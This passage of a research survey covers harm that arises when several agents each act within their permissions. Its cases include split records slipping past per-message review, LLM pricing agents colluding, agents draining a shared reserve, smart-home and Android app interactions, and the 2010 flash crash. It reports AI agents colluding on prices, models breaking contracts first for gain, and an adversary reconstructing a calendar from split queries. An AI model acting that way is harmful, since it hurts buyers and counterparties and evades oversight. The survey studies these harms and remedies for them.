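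In their controlled test, they split protected records among several messages and checked that each message would pass such a filter. They then reviewed the same proposals in two ways. When the reviewer looked at each message separately, 413 of 480 prohibited uses went ahead, but none did when it looked at all the messages together. Authorised uses succeeded in 459 of 480 cases under either kind of review, so reviewing the messages together did not reduce legitimate use.

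Zhang and colleagues point out that this test measures how the failure works, not how common it is. In another test, models wrote their own messages from the pieces they received, and a prohibited record came together in only 3 of 60 cases. But the models completed the authorised use in only 15 of the 60, so they may have leaked little partly because they were bad at putting records together. More capable agents could complete the authorised use more often and also leak more often.

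When Zhang and colleagues spread records over as many agents as possible, the reviewer saw all of the records but still failed to connect them in 19 of 168 cases.

### High prices without an agreement

When all sellers charge more than they could under competition, they jointly harm buyers. A seller that doubles its price alone mostly loses customers, but if every seller does so, customers have no cheaper alternative. No seller exceeds its permissions, because each may set its own price.

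An invented example shows how sellers can keep prices up without talking to each other. Two sellers each pay 10 for an item. In every round, 100 buyers choose the cheaper offer, or split evenly if the prices are equal, and none will pay more than 14. If both sellers charge 14, each earns 50 × 4 = 200 a round. A seller that cuts its price to 13 gets every customer and earns 300. If the other responds by charging 11 and the first matches it, each earns 50 a round. The cut gains the first seller 100 once but loses it 150 in every later round, so each seller has a reason to stay at 14 as long as it expects the other to respond this way.

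Researchers first found collusive pricing in programs simpler than language-model agents. In 2020, Calvano and colleagues showed that programs using Q-learning, a method of learning from trial and error, can learn to charge more than the competitive price, according to *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026). Fish and colleagues then tested whether language-model agents do the same without instructions to collude. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) describes later findings that these agents collude under a variety of prompts and may start colluding sooner than programs that learn by trial and error.

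Sellers can also avoid competition by dividing up the market. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment by Lin and colleagues in which language-model firms chose how much of several products to sell. The firms remembered earlier rounds but could not message each other, yet they came to specialise in different products.

Anthropic put between three and eight agents in a pricing game and told each to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they began to collude almost at once and had agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When Anthropic removed every direct channel, they matched each other's prices to the penny by reading the public listings.

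Anthropic also counts the second result as collusion, but gives weaker evidence for it. Sellers with identical products and costs would also charge identical prices under fierce competition, so the test is how far the price was above cost. Anthropic reports neither that figure nor the number of games. The agreement on minimum prices is much clearer evidence, but the coordination there was deliberate.

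It is also an open question whether prices stay high when the sellers' agents differ. Most laboratory markets contain copies of one language model, whereas real competitors may use different models, instructions and data. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* studies such differences with a market model in which, for example, some agents see more of their rivals' past prices than others.

### A reserve that four agents emptied

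Experiments with shared resources show joint harm most clearly, because no single agent takes enough to cause it. *Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) simulates four electricity users who have spare power by day and each need 10 kilowatt-hours (kWh) at night. After using its own spare power, each user is 2.75 kWh short and can request that amount from a shared reserve. The four shortfalls total 11 kWh a round.

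The reserve holds up to 60 kWh and starts half full. It refills fastest when it is half full and not at all when it is empty. The table shows the condition with the greatest scarcity. Its values are calculated from the study's refill rule and ignore equipment wear.

| Energy in the reserve | Refill in one round | Loss if the agents take 11 kWh |
|---|---|---|
| 30 kWh | 9.2 kWh | 1.8 kWh |
| 20 kWh | 8.1 kWh | 2.9 kWh |
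| 10 kWh | 5.1 kWh | 5.9 kWh |

The loss grows as the reserve shrinks, so a seemingly minor early shortfall gets steadily worse. A single agent taking 2.75 kWh would do no harm. At the start, the four agents could have kept the reserve steady by each using about 0.5 kWh less of its 10 kWh.

The instructions told each agent to keep its own service running throughout the simulation. They also warned that heavy use could reduce the reserve for everybody, but did not ask the agents to protect it. The agents could not communicate or see what the others had taken. Each run used four copies of GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite or Grok-4.3.

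The agents kept the reserve at a healthy level when it could refill as fast as they drew on it. When scarcity was greatest, they emptied it within the 24 rounds in 29 of 30 runs. Almost all the resulting shortage came in the second half of the run and affected the same agents that caused it.

Self-interest alone does not explain this. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues calculated how selfish planners would use the same reserve. Planners who valued each round at 95 per cent of the one before preserved the reserve, but those who valued it at 90 per cent drained it. The language models behaved more like the impatient planners. They may have planned badly, misunderstood how the reserve refills or failed to anticipate one another, but the experiment does not show which. With more reasoning effort, Gemini came much closer to preserving the reserve, but GPT and Grok did not improve.

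Letting agents make rules together helps only sometimes. An earlier study found that most groups of language-model agents failed to preserve the fish in a fishing game called GovSim. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) let five agents in that game propose laws, vote on them and live under those that passed. This helped the group survive when fish were plentiful. When there were too few fish to feed all five, the agents drafted laws that would have saved the group by removing some members, but then voted those laws down, which is hard to call a failure of cooperation.

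### Why larger groups do worse

In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked each of three models to describe strategies in words and then turn each strategy into a short program. They requested selfish strategies in some cases and strategies that served the group in others. Each program could play against hundreds of others without running a model at every step.

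In one of their games, players draw on a shared resource, and in each round a player takes either a modest share or twice as much. The figures below come from applying the game's rules to a full stock when one player takes the double share and the rest take the modest one.

| Players | Extra gain for that player now | Its loss next round if it returns to the modest share |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 units | 0.31 units |
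| 64 | 2 units | 0.02 units |

The extra gain is the same in both groups, but in the larger group, the other players bear nearly all the later loss. If everyone takes the double share at once, the stock is gone permanently.

Willis and colleagues then simulated 512 users who tended to copy whichever model and attitude had earned more. They scored the results from 0 per cent, the lowest possible total reward, to 100 per cent, the highest. In the resource game, groups of four ended at 91 per cent and groups of 64 at 15 per cent. The larger groups also scored lower in two other games. The score fell from 65 to 4 per cent in a game where contributions to a common fund double in value before all the players share them, and from 57 to 23 per cent in a game where the group avoids a disaster if at least half its members contribute.

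A group of 64 whose strategies all came from Gemini reached only about 50 per cent in the resource game, even though every strategy aimed to serve the group. The simulation assumes that users care only about payoffs and can easily change their agent's instructions, so it indicates where imitation might lead but not how quickly real users would reach that outcome.

Agents built on the same model can also conflict because they tend to make the same choices. In one of Anthropic's experiments, 18 of 30 agents independently gave their branch of a project the same name. If two maintenance programs each picked an hour of the day at random, they would run at the same time about 4 per cent of the time. If both chose the quietest hour of the night instead, they would nearly always pick the same one.

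Anthropic asked agents to get jobs through a system with limited capacity. The agents, which had no way to coordinate, set up programs that requested a place 30 times a second. One agent making requests that often might only have been a nuisance, but in one run the agents together made 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117 jobs.

### From simulated agents to systems in use

Most of these experiments use far fewer agents than a large deployment would. Lee, Bu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* that a system of two or three agents is too small for some collective effects to appear, such as opinions cascading through a population. Willis and colleagues reached hundreds of participants, but only by replacing the agents with fixed programs.

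The choice of model also limits how far the results apply to current systems. The studies of the energy reserve and of large groups mostly used small, inexpensive models with little reasoning effort. Stronger models might plan further ahead, as Gemini did when it had more time to reason. They might also be better at combining protected information or keeping prices high. Field data can't yet show whether they are better at keeping prices high. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* notes that companies have only recently begun to let language models set prices.

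Laboratory experiments cannot show how often agents in use meet the situations tested. Claude Sonnet 4.5 acted on the other agent's pipeline in every episode that combined a competitive reward, a listed action and a stated consequence, and in none when the action was not listed. If one workplace in a hundred used the first arrangement and the rest used the second, the overall rate would be about 1 per cent, but if half used the first, it would be about 50 per cent. Finding the true share requires looking at how companies set up their agents.

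## Joint harm observed in deployed systems

Companies have only recently begun to run groups of language-model agents, but simpler programs, each with its own permissions, have run side by side in homes, on phones and in markets for years. Some researchers search these programs' code for dangerous combinations, and others reconstruct what happened from records of prices and trades.

### Smart-home apps

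Samsung's SmartThings platform runs small apps that react to sensors and control devices such as lights, heaters and door locks. When homeowners install an app, they choose which devices it may use. Different developers write the apps, and members of a family may install them at different times, so perhaps no one ever considers all the apps together.

*Cross-App Interference Threats in Smart Homes* (2018) describes two apps that can both lock the front door. LockItWhenILeave locks it when a sensor detects that the owner has left. NFCTagToggle lets her press a button on her phone to reverse the state of her appliances and locks. If she presses the button after leaving, meaning to turn everything off and lock the door, she unlocks it instead, because LockItWhenILeave has already locked it. Both apps work as intended on devices she assigned to them, and neither would have left the door unlocked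 without the other.

The same study tested all 4,005 pairs of 90 apps and found that many interfered with each other. Some of the problems were also reproduced on real devices. Others involved chains of more than two apps. For example, one app turns on a power outlet when it detects motion, another changes the home's mode when a switch turns on, and a third restores a saved set of lock positions whenever the mode changes. Together, they can unlock a door when something moves. But the tests treated apps that use the same type of device as if they used the same device, so the results overstate the problem for a home with several lamps.

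*Soteria* (Celik, McDaniel and Tan, 2018) used model checking, a method that explores the states a program can reach and compares them with a list of requirements, to check 65 apps against 35 requirements. Nine apps, all from a user forum, broke at least one requirement on their own. None of the 35 apps that Samsung had reviewed did.

Celik and colleagues then examined 28 groups of apps that someone might install together, and three groups broke requirements. In one, two apps that had each passed both Samsung's review and the individual check sent opposite commands to the same switch when a door opened. In another, an app changed the home's mode when a switch turned off, and other apps responded by cutting power to the security system, the smoke detector and the heater. They report 11 violations in the three groups, but they count a requirement once for each group that broke it, and only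 eight different requirements were broken. Two of the apps involved had already failed the individual check.

*IoTSan* (Nguyen, Song and colleagues, 2018) describes a similar check on 150 apps in 76 setups. It reports 147 violations and attributes 135 to interactions between apps and 12 to failed devices or lost messages.

| Violation attributed to apps | 6 setups by the researchers | 70 setups by student volunteers |
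|---|---|---|
| Contradictory commands to one device | 8 | 19 |
| The same command sent repeatedly | 10 | 12 |
| Unsafe physical state | 20 | 66 |

In one unsafe state, which required four apps, the front door was unlocked while people were asleep. Two apps controlled the lights. When the lights went off at night, a third app changed the home's mode, and the fourth, Unlock Door, responded by unlocking the door. All four stayed within their technical permissions, because the setup gave Unlock Door control of the lock. But Unlock Door's description suggests that it unlocks the door only when the user asks, so the app did more than an owner who read the description would have agreed to.

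The figure of 135 overstates joint harm. Telling a light twice to turn on is usually harmless. At least one of the unsafe states came from a single app, which turned off a heater on a cold night. Others came from mistakes in setting up the apps. Five of the seven students misunderstood a thermostat app and gave it control of both a heater and an air conditioner, which it then turned on at the same time. Nguyen and colleagues also looked more closely at 11 suspect apps from the marketplace. Six of these apps broke a requirement in every setup, even when no other app was installed.

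Both teams looked for dangerous states that the code allows, and neither recorded an accident in anyone's home. They also had to decide what counts as dangerous. When Celik and colleagues asked users about an app that sounds an alarm when there is no water, one said he used his flood sensor this way to know when to water his Christmas trees.

Some interactions would be hard to notice in a real home. *A Survey on Conflict Detection in IoT-based Smart Homes* (2023) gives the example of a burglar alarm that works only in sleep mode and another rule that switches the home to away mode when the owner leaves, which disables the alarm. A log of the apps' actions would contain nothing unusual, because the harm comes from the alarm not sounding when it should.

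### Phone apps that pass data on

Android phones grant permissions to each app separately, but apps can also send each other messages. An app with permission to read the phone's location can therefore pass it to an app without that permission. Bosu, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Collusive Data Leak and More*, searched for such cases among 110,150 apps, 100,206 from the Google Play store and the rest from a malware collection. Their software, DIALDroid, traced sensitive data through each app's code and matched the apps that could send it with the apps that could receive it. The table shows the results for the Google Play apps.

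| What the receiving app does | Sending apps | Receiving apps | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gets data it has no permission to read, and passes it on | 33 | 1,792 | 16,712 |
| Gets data it has no permission to read, but does not pass it on | 62 | 44,514 | 1,032,321 |
| Gets data it has permission to read, and passes it on | 21 | 1,040 | 6,783 |

These numbers shrink under a stricter definition of a leak. Bosu and colleagues count an app as passing data on even if it only writes the data to a log or a settings file on the phone. When they counted only data that left by text message or over the web, the 16,712 pairs in the first row fell to 325. They also checked the code of ten pairs by hand and found that in five, the receiving app accepted the message but had no code to process its contents, so it might have crashed or done nothing.

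Even a real transfer may be harmless. In one of the 16,712 pairs, an app for paraglider pilots puts the pilot's location into a message and passes it to a texting app, which sends it to a phone number. The texting app has no permission to read locations, so this gets around the location permission, but a pilot may want to text her location to somebody.

Every app in these pairs stayed within its technical permissions, and a leak needed two apps because one could read the data and the other sent it on. But a few careless senders caused most of the problem. An app that shows Muslim prayer times sent out the user's location without naming a recipient, and 1,540 other apps could have picked it up. Bosu and colleagues advise developers to name the recipient whenever they send sensitive data. A rule that applied only to senders would prevent many of these leaks and still let apps share data with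 recipients their developers had chosen. Separate permissions work much better here than for the two servers, where any ban that prevented the outage also stopped somebody's updates.

Bosu and colleagues use "collusive" to describe the flow of data in these leaks, whether or not the developers planned it, and say they could not determine the developers' intentions. Some developers probably did plan it, since malware made up 9 per cent of all the apps but was the source of 52 per cent of the leaks. However, over 99 per cent of the messages between apps carried nothing sensitive. *Distinguishing between malicious app collusion and benign app collaboration* (2018) likewise notes that most communication between apps is there by design.

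Apps can also pool permissions without exchanging messages. Taylor (2017) describes an attack by a library, which is ready-made code that many developers build into their apps. If one app has permission to read a user's contacts and another has permission to read her location, a library included in both apps can collect both kinds of data. Each app stays within its permissions, but the same company's code runs in both, so it is debatable whether this involves several agents or one agent with several sets of permissions.

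### The crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and mostly recovered within about half an hour. Staff of the CFTC and SEC, the federal futures and securities regulators, published the official account in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). They reported that a mutual fund company set out to sell about $4.1 billion of E-minis, futures contracts that track the S&P 500 index of US shares, to protect itself against losses on shares it held. Its program aimed to sell the 75,000 contracts at a rate equal to 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.

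Trading volume was a poor guide to how much the market could absorb because high-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell very quickly, were passing the same contracts back and forth. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* quotes a passage of the official report about 14 seconds in which these traders traded over 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold. Each resale added to the volume without adding a buyer who wanted to keep the contract. A program that aims to sell 9 per cent of volume would try to sell about 2,400 more contracts in response to 27,000 extra trades.

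By then, orders to buy E-minis had fallen from $6 billion at the start of the day to $58 million. The exchange paused E-mini trading for five seconds, and the price began to recover, but many individual shares kept falling. Over 20,000 trades, many for retail customers, went through at prices at least 60 per cent different from those a few minutes earlier.

In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues studied account-level records of E-mini trades from that day and the three days before. They found that high-frequency traders responded to price changes during the crash just as they had before it. The short-term traders who normally stand between buyers and sellers never held more than 6,000 contracts together, far too few to absorb an order for 75,000. They had no duty to buy more, because the E-mini market does not oblige anyone to keep trading. These findings fit the official account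 but do not independently confirm it, because the regulators had relied partly on an early version of the same analysis.

Menkveld and Yueshen, in *The Flash Crash: A Cautionary Tale About Highly Fragmented Markets*, put more weight on traders who work across several markets. These traders normally buy where a price has dropped and sell the equivalent elsewhere, which connects a large seller with buyers in other markets. When these traders stop, a large seller meets only local buyers (Menkveld 2017). Menkveld and Yueshen's article in INSEAD Knowledge, a business school's magazine, reports that the shares whose prices first diverged across markets were also the first to crash. They call their evidence for this explanation suggestive.

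The crash was joint harm only if the sell program could not have caused it alone, and explanations differ on whether it could. If the high-frequency traders and everyone else were behaving normally, the program was enough to cause the crash, and the harm was not joint. The harm was joint if the price would have held as long as the cross-market traders kept buying, because the crash then required both the program and their withdrawal. The official account is closer to the second view, since it describes an already unusually volatile market and buyers who were unable or unwilling to step in.

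The regulators found that the seller's program produced the largest change in any trader's daily position since the start of that year. Press reports identified the seller as Waddell & Reed. Nautilus' *Why the Flash Crash Really Matters* says such firms may make dozens or even hundreds of similar trades a year without trouble, but the comparison is weak because this trade was unusually large.

At least one participant broke the rules. In April 2015, police arrested Navinder Singh Sarao, a futures trader based in the United Kingdom. Prosecutors accused him of placing large sell orders that he never meant to fill, and regulators said he did this on the day of the crash and directly contributed to it. In 2016, Sarao pleaded guilty to wire fraud and to spoofing, the offence of placing such orders. His plea does not establish how much of the fall he caused. The mutual fund company and the high-frequency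 traders may all have complied with the rules, but nobody has shown that the market would still have crashed if every participant had complied.

### Pricing software at petrol stations

Pricing programs can keep prices high without any agreement in laboratory experiments. The best-known evidence from a real market comes from German petrol stations, which Assad, Clark, Ershov and Xu studied in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*. Pricing software became widely available to these stations in 2017. No public record shows which stations bought it, so Assad and colleagues inferred this from sudden changes in how often a station changed its price, by how much, and how quickly it responded to its rivals.

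In the paper's 2020 version, adoption raised profit margins by an average of 9 per cent at stations with local competitors but made no difference at stations without any. The results for areas with exactly two stations are the most relevant to joint harm.

| Local market | Change in margins |
|---|---|
| One station, which adopts the software | none found |
| Two stations, of which one adopts | none found |
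| Two stations, which both adopt | up 28 per cent |

Each station may set its own price and buy whatever software it likes. Drivers paid more when two competing stations both adopted the software, but adoption by only one did them no measurable harm. Stations without competitors did not see their margins rise, which helps rule out the explanation that the software raised margins simply by predicting demand better, since better predictions should have helped those stations too.

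But the stations did not adopt the software at random. Two neighbouring stations might both have bought it because their local market was already changing, for example because a new road was bringing in drivers who don't compare prices. Assad and colleagues try to correct for this by using decisions made at brand headquarters. If a whole brand adopts the software, each of its stations is more likely to do so for reasons unrelated to its local market. This correction fails if the brand changed other parts of its pricing policy at the same time. And because adoption is inferred from prices, the study cannot show whether two rivals used the same supplier, which matters in law.

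Competition law in the United States and the European Union forbids rivals to agree on prices, but generally allows each firm to respond independently to what the others charge. Courts and regulators have therefore looked for a shared arrangement behind the software. In *Eturas* (2016), the EU's Court of Justice considered a Lithuanian booking system whose operator had capped the discounts that travel agencies could offer. The court ruled that agencies could be presumed to have colluded if they knew about the cap and did not distance themselves from it.

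In August 2024, the US Justice Department sued RealPage, whose software recommends rents, alleging that competing landlords supplied it with confidential data. A settlement proposed in November 2025 would limit the use of such data. But in *Gibson v. Cendyn* (2025), a federal appeals court ruled that Las Vegas hotels had not restrained trade merely by each licensing the same pricing software. A California law that took effect in January 2026 bans using a shared pricing algorithm as part of a conspiracy, and bans coercing others to follow its recommendations.

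Under rules like these, two petrol stations would probably both be acting lawfully if their programs learned to match each other's prices without any agreement or shared data. If Assad and colleagues are right about the cause, the petrol stations are the clearest case of joint harm in a real market.

### Harmless combinations and missing reports

None of these studies gives the rate at which permitted actions combine to cause harm, because harmless combinations mostly go unrecorded. Celik and colleagues assembled their 28 groups themselves, so the three that broke a requirement don't show that 11 per cent of smart homes are unsafe. In the phone study, there are about ten billion ways to choose one sender and one receiver from 100,206 apps, so the 16,712 pairs in the first row of the table are about one in 600,000. But people don't choose apps at random, and Bosu and colleagues did not measure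 how many phones had both apps of a pair. For markets, there is no count of the days on which a large sell program ran alongside fast traders without causing harm.

The field evidence also comes from older kinds of software. None of these studies documents a case from 2025 or 2026 in which several language-model agents caused harm while each stayed within its delegated scope. The unauthorised-access incidents that AI laboratories disclosed in 2026 are weak evidence on this question, because they were mainly breaches of the scope the developers had intended.

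The lack of a documented case does not show that such harm is rare. Security teams usually investigate when an agent does something it was not supposed to do. If two maintenance programs together took a website down, the access log would contain two routine updates, and the company might well record the outage as a scheduling mistake.

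## Managing the external costs of permitted actions

If two routine updates take a website down, the visitors bear the loss unless some rule shifts it to the people responsible for the updates. Economists and lawyers have worked out several such rules, mostly for pollution, and the example of the three factories on the river helps compare them. Suppose each factory gains 40 by dumping its waste on the most popular day instead of another day. The river can absorb waste from two of them that day, but if all three dump, the fish die and the people who fish there lose 90.

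| Factories that dump on the popular day | Their gains | Damage | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| 2 | 80 | 0 | 80 |
| 3 | 120 | 90 | 30 |

The total is highest when two factories dump and one moves to another day.

### Dividing the damage

Suppose the factories must compensate the fishers and split the bill equally. If all three dump, each pays 30 and still comes out 10 ahead, so all three dump and the total gain is 30.

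Now suppose each factory pays for all the damage that its own restraint would have avoided. If all three dump, any one of them could have saved the fish by moving, so each owes 90. A factory that expects the other two to dump would lose 50 by joining them, so it moves. The total is then 80, and nobody owes damages because the fish live.

If all three dumped, this rule would collect 270 for damage of 90. The surplus of 180 cannot go to the factories, because a refund of 60 each would cut their net payments to 30 and they would all dump again. If it went to the fishers, they would profit from the fish dying. The surplus has to go to an outsider, preferably one with no influence over when the factories dump.

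The economist Bengt Holmström proved a general version of this in *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982). When an outsider can see only what a team produces together, no rule that divides the joint result exactly among the members can give all of them the right incentive. Suppose the damage to the river rises by 3 for every extra gram of pollutant, and the regulator can measure only the total. A factory takes the full cost of an extra gram into account only if its own bill rises by 3. Since the regulator doesn't know who dumped the gram, all three bills must rise by 3, so the regulator collects 9 for damage of 3.

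His theorem assumes that each member can adjust its effort gradually. When each factory can only choose whether to dump, an unequal split can work. If factory *a* must pay 50 of the 90 and the others 20 each, *a* moves, and the bills add up to the damage. But this rule has to single out one factory in advance, as the gap-free law with one ban did.

Charging each factory 90 treats them alike but doesn't determine which one moves. If they cannot communicate and all dump with the same probability, that probability settles at two in three, where the expected charge equals the gain of 40. All three then dump in 8 cases out of 27, and the total gain, net of harm, averages about 53 instead of 80.

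### Pigou's tax

A regulator can also charge for the act itself, without waiting for damage. Arthur Pigou proposed such taxes in *The Economics of Welfare* (1920). *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) defines a Pigouvian tax as a charge per unit equal to the marginal external cost, the cost one more unit imposes on others. If each extra gram does damage of 3 and the regulator can measure every factory's discharge, a tax of 3 per gram gives each factory the right incentive. Holmström's problem disappears because each factory pays only for its own grams.

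The same tax works badly when the damage jumps at a threshold. The first two factories to dump on the popular day do no damage and the third does 90, but a flat tax charges all three the same amount. All three dump if the tax is 39, and none does if it is 41. *The AI Layoff Trap*, which applies the idea to firms that automate jobs, argues that even a badly aimed tax brings a substantial gain. That is plausible when the cost rises smoothly, but here a tax of 39 prevents none of the damage.

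A flat tax does better if the factories differ. If they gain 30, 40 and 50, a tax of 35 leads only the first to move, and the total is 90. But the regulator has to know roughly what each factory gains to choose the rate. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that if the tax underestimates the external cost, part of that cost remains unpriced.

Proposals to tax AI would mostly tax something easy to measure. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026) lists data-centre electricity use, carbon emissions and computation. These taxes may suit environmental costs but would do little about joint harm. For example, the update that takes the second server offline uses no more electricity than the one before it.

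### Coase's bargains

Ronald Coase argued in *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960) that the parties can sometimes solve the problem themselves. Suppose the law lets the factories dump without paying for damage. The fishers stand to lose 90, while a factory gives up only 40 by moving, so they could pay one factory 60 to move, and both sides would gain. Now suppose the fishers have the right to forbid any dumping that kills the fish. The third factory would have to pay them at least 90 for permission worth only 40 to it, so it moves. The total is 80 in both cases, though the fishers are 60 better off in the second.

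The argument requires clearly defined rights and cheap bargaining. Coase stressed that bargaining is often expensive. If 90 fishers each stand to lose 1, they have to raise more than 40 among themselves, though each would prefer to let the others pay. They would gain at most 50 from the deal, so it won't happen if organising it costs more than that.

Bargains between learning programs have similar limits. *Learning to Mitigate Externalities* (2024) studies two players who learn from experience which actions are best, where one player's actions affect the other. When they learn independently, their total reward falls short of the best possible, but payments between them raise it to that level. *Microeconomic Foundations of Multi-Agent Learning* (2026) describes this result as an online analogue of Coase's theorem. The proof covers only two players and leaves open whether the result holds for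 larger groups, such as two maintenance programs and one visitor.

### Property, liability and inalienability

*Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability* (Guido Calabresi and A. Douglas Melamed, 1972) describes three ways the law can protect an entitlement. Under a property rule, nobody may kill the fish unless the fishers agree to a price. Under a liability rule, the factories may kill the fish without the fishers' consent but must pay damages that a court sets. Under an inalienability rule, the fishers may not sell their consent.

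The property rule keeps the third factory out, because no price suits both sides. But it gives every fisher a veto, so if a larger project needed the consent of all 90, the last to agree could demand most of the profit. A liability rule avoids this because a court sets the price. In the river case, its effect depends on how the court divides the damages, and all three factories dump if the court divides them equally. Calabresi and Melamed also described a reverse liability rule, under which the factories would have the right to dump, but the fishers could force one to move by paying its court-assessed loss of 40.

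An inalienability rule makes sense when a sale would harm people outside the deal, such as townspeople who drink from the river. An operator can build a similar rule into software by requiring that the last working server stay online no matter how much anyone offers to pay.

### A shared cap with tradeable permits

A regulator who knows that the river can take waste from two factories a day can limit how many dump each day. Suppose a public record has two places for each day, and a factory may dump only after claiming one. This allows all 24 safe schedules and excludes the three harmful ones. Every factory can still claim a place, because there are six places for three factories.

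Each factory's permission now depends on what the others have claimed, so every factory needs access to the same current record. The record also has to handle two factories claiming the last place at the same instant.

Someone must also decide who gets the places. First come, first served favours the quickest factory, which may not be the one that benefits most. A lottery is fairer but also ignores how much each factory would benefit. Suppose the factories gain 30, 40 and 50, and the first two win the places on the popular day. The total is 70. If the winners may sell their places, the third factory can buy the first one's place for any price between 30 and 50, and the total rises to 90. The regulator doesn't need to know what each factory gains for this to work. John Dales proposed a market of this kind for water pollution in *Pollution, Property and Prices* (1968).

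Martin Weitzman's *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974) helps explain why a cap suits this river better than a tax. When a regulator is unsure what restraint costs the polluters, a limit on quantity is safer if the damage rises steeply, and here it jumps from 0 to 90 at the third factory. But the right cap depends on the weather, since a cap of two would let the fish die in a drought and might exclude a factory needlessly after heavy rain. A factory could also keep a rival out by buying places it doesn't need. If places are assigned by lottery, a software agent that can register under many names can win most of them.

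### Binding contracts between agents

The factories could also fix the equal split themselves. If *a* agrees to move and *b* and *c* each pay it 15, *a* ends up with 30 and the other two with 25 each, whereas all three would get 10 if they all dumped. Holmström's theorem does not rule this out, because the contract depends on who dumped as well as on the damage.

In *Get It in Writing*, Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell (2022) gave learning programs contracts of this kind. One agent proposes a set of payments, and any other agent can veto it. Once all accept, the software applies the payments to their rewards, so no agent can break the contract. Their simplest example is a prisoner's dilemma in which both agents get −1 if they cooperate and −2 if they defect, while a lone defector gets 0 and the other gets −3. Under the contract, a defector pays the other agent 1.5. If only one defects,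 both then get −1.5, so each agent does better by cooperating whatever the other does.

With sufficiently detailed contracts and full information, every stable outcome provably has the highest possible total reward. "Stable" here means a subgame-perfect equilibrium, in which no agent could gain by changing its behaviour at any point in the game. But the agent that proposes the contract can keep the entire gain, and the result can fail if more than one agent is allowed to propose contracts.

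They also trained groups of two, four and eight agents in five games, with five runs for each setting. In one game, an ambulance approaches a merge behind slower cars. Each step of delay reduces the ambulance's reward by 100 and a car's by only 1, so the ambulance can transfer reward to the cars in exchange for holding back. Contracts led to a higher total reward than selfish training in every setting but one, where two agents gathered apples on a grid so wide that they hardly met. In the harder games, this improvement required agents to practise under random contracts before they chose their own.

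*History Matters* (2026) reports a smaller experiment with two programs that take turns deciding whether to help each other at a small loss to themselves. Without payments, neither ever helped. After 5,000 training episodes with payments, each paid the other for help, and both always gave it.

Language-model agents can write contracts without special training. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six models in four games where selfish play leaves everybody worse off. Each agent proposed a contract, the agents voted on the proposals, and the winning contract took effect only if every agent accepted it. The table compares contracts with other arrangements on a scale from 0 (everybody defects) to 100 (everybody cooperates).

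| Arrangement | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 7 |
| New partners each round, with long histories of past behaviour | 23 |
| New partners each round, with only the partner's own history | 32 |
| Repeated play with the same partner | 59 |
| A mediator that acts for agents who delegate to it | 70 |
| A binding contract | 80 |

In theory, nearly all of these arrangements can sustain full cooperation, so the differences in results reflect how well the models used them. When Tewolde and colleagues let models that earned more gradually replace the others, the scores for contracts, mediators and repeated play rose to 99 or more. This suggests that cooperation could last even when competing users each pick the most profitable model.

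In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026), pairs of agents crossed a board by giving up a coloured chip for each square. Without a contract, agents could promise to give up chips for each other's moves, but they broke about a third of these promises. Contracts that the software automatically carried out raised the joint reward from 77 to 89 per cent of the maximum.

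On boards where neither agent could finish alone, both finished in 61 per cent of games without a contract and 79 per cent with an automatic one. When the contract stayed in ordinary language and a separate model interpreted it, both finished in 46 per cent. The agents agreed on about as many moves as before but then made fewer of the extra trades they still needed, usually because they thought the contract was enough. Most models played each board only once, always against a copy of themselves.

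These contracts protect only the people who sign them. If sellers could write binding contracts, they could promise to keep prices high and punish anyone who undercut the rest, which is why Tewolde and colleagues warn about collusion. A contract between the factories helps the fishers only because some other rule already makes the factories pay for dead fish.

### Contracts that agents can break

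In most of these experiments, the software guarantees payment, but many real agreements depend on the parties' good faith. *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (Sajja, Zimmermann et al., 2026) tests a contract without automatic enforcement. A customer and a caterer alternate payments and deliveries for 11 weeks while ingredient prices change and food spoils.

Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol each played both roles against a program that kept its side of the contract as long as the other player did. The models broke the contract first in 16 to 90 per cent of games, depending on the model and role. As a customer, GPT-5.6 Sol usually withheld the last payment after receiving all the food, and earned an average of 366, compared with 344 for a program that complied. Making the contracts easier to fulfil did not reduce the violations.

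The rates fell to between 2.8 and 13.1 per cent when Sajja and colleagues told the agents not to break a contract first, or that they would deal with the same partner again. The agents also earned less, so a user who cares only about profit has a reason to leave such instructions out. Sajja and colleagues conclude that real institutions will have to give agents an incentive to comply.

### Markets and institutions for agents

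*Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) suggests that markets could distribute harms and risks, as well as goods, between agents. The paper does not test this proposal experimentally, and a market can allocate a harm only after somebody has identified it and decided who may cause it.

In *Agentic Societies Need a Social Harness*, Chugh, Singh and colleagues (2026) test their diagnosis but not their proposed remedy. They had agents schedule meetings for a professor and up to seven other people, with ten runs for each setting. In one arrangement, Claude Opus 4.8 acted for the professor and GPT-5.4 for seven teaching assistants who all had to attend one meeting. The agents never succeeded when they kept each conversation separate, but succeeded in nine runs out of ten when each agent could draw on all its conversations at once.

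Sending every message to the whole group in a fixed order made many messages unnecessary but did not remove the confusion. An agent could start writing a reply before it saw the latest message, so agents sent proposals without having seen each other's. The two maintenance programs that check each other's servers at the same instant have the same problem.

In another test, an adversary had several students' agents each ask when the professor was free on one weekday, then combined the answers to reconstruct the professor's schedule for the week. Each request looked ordinary on its own. The professor's agent disclosed free times and the names of calendar events in every run.

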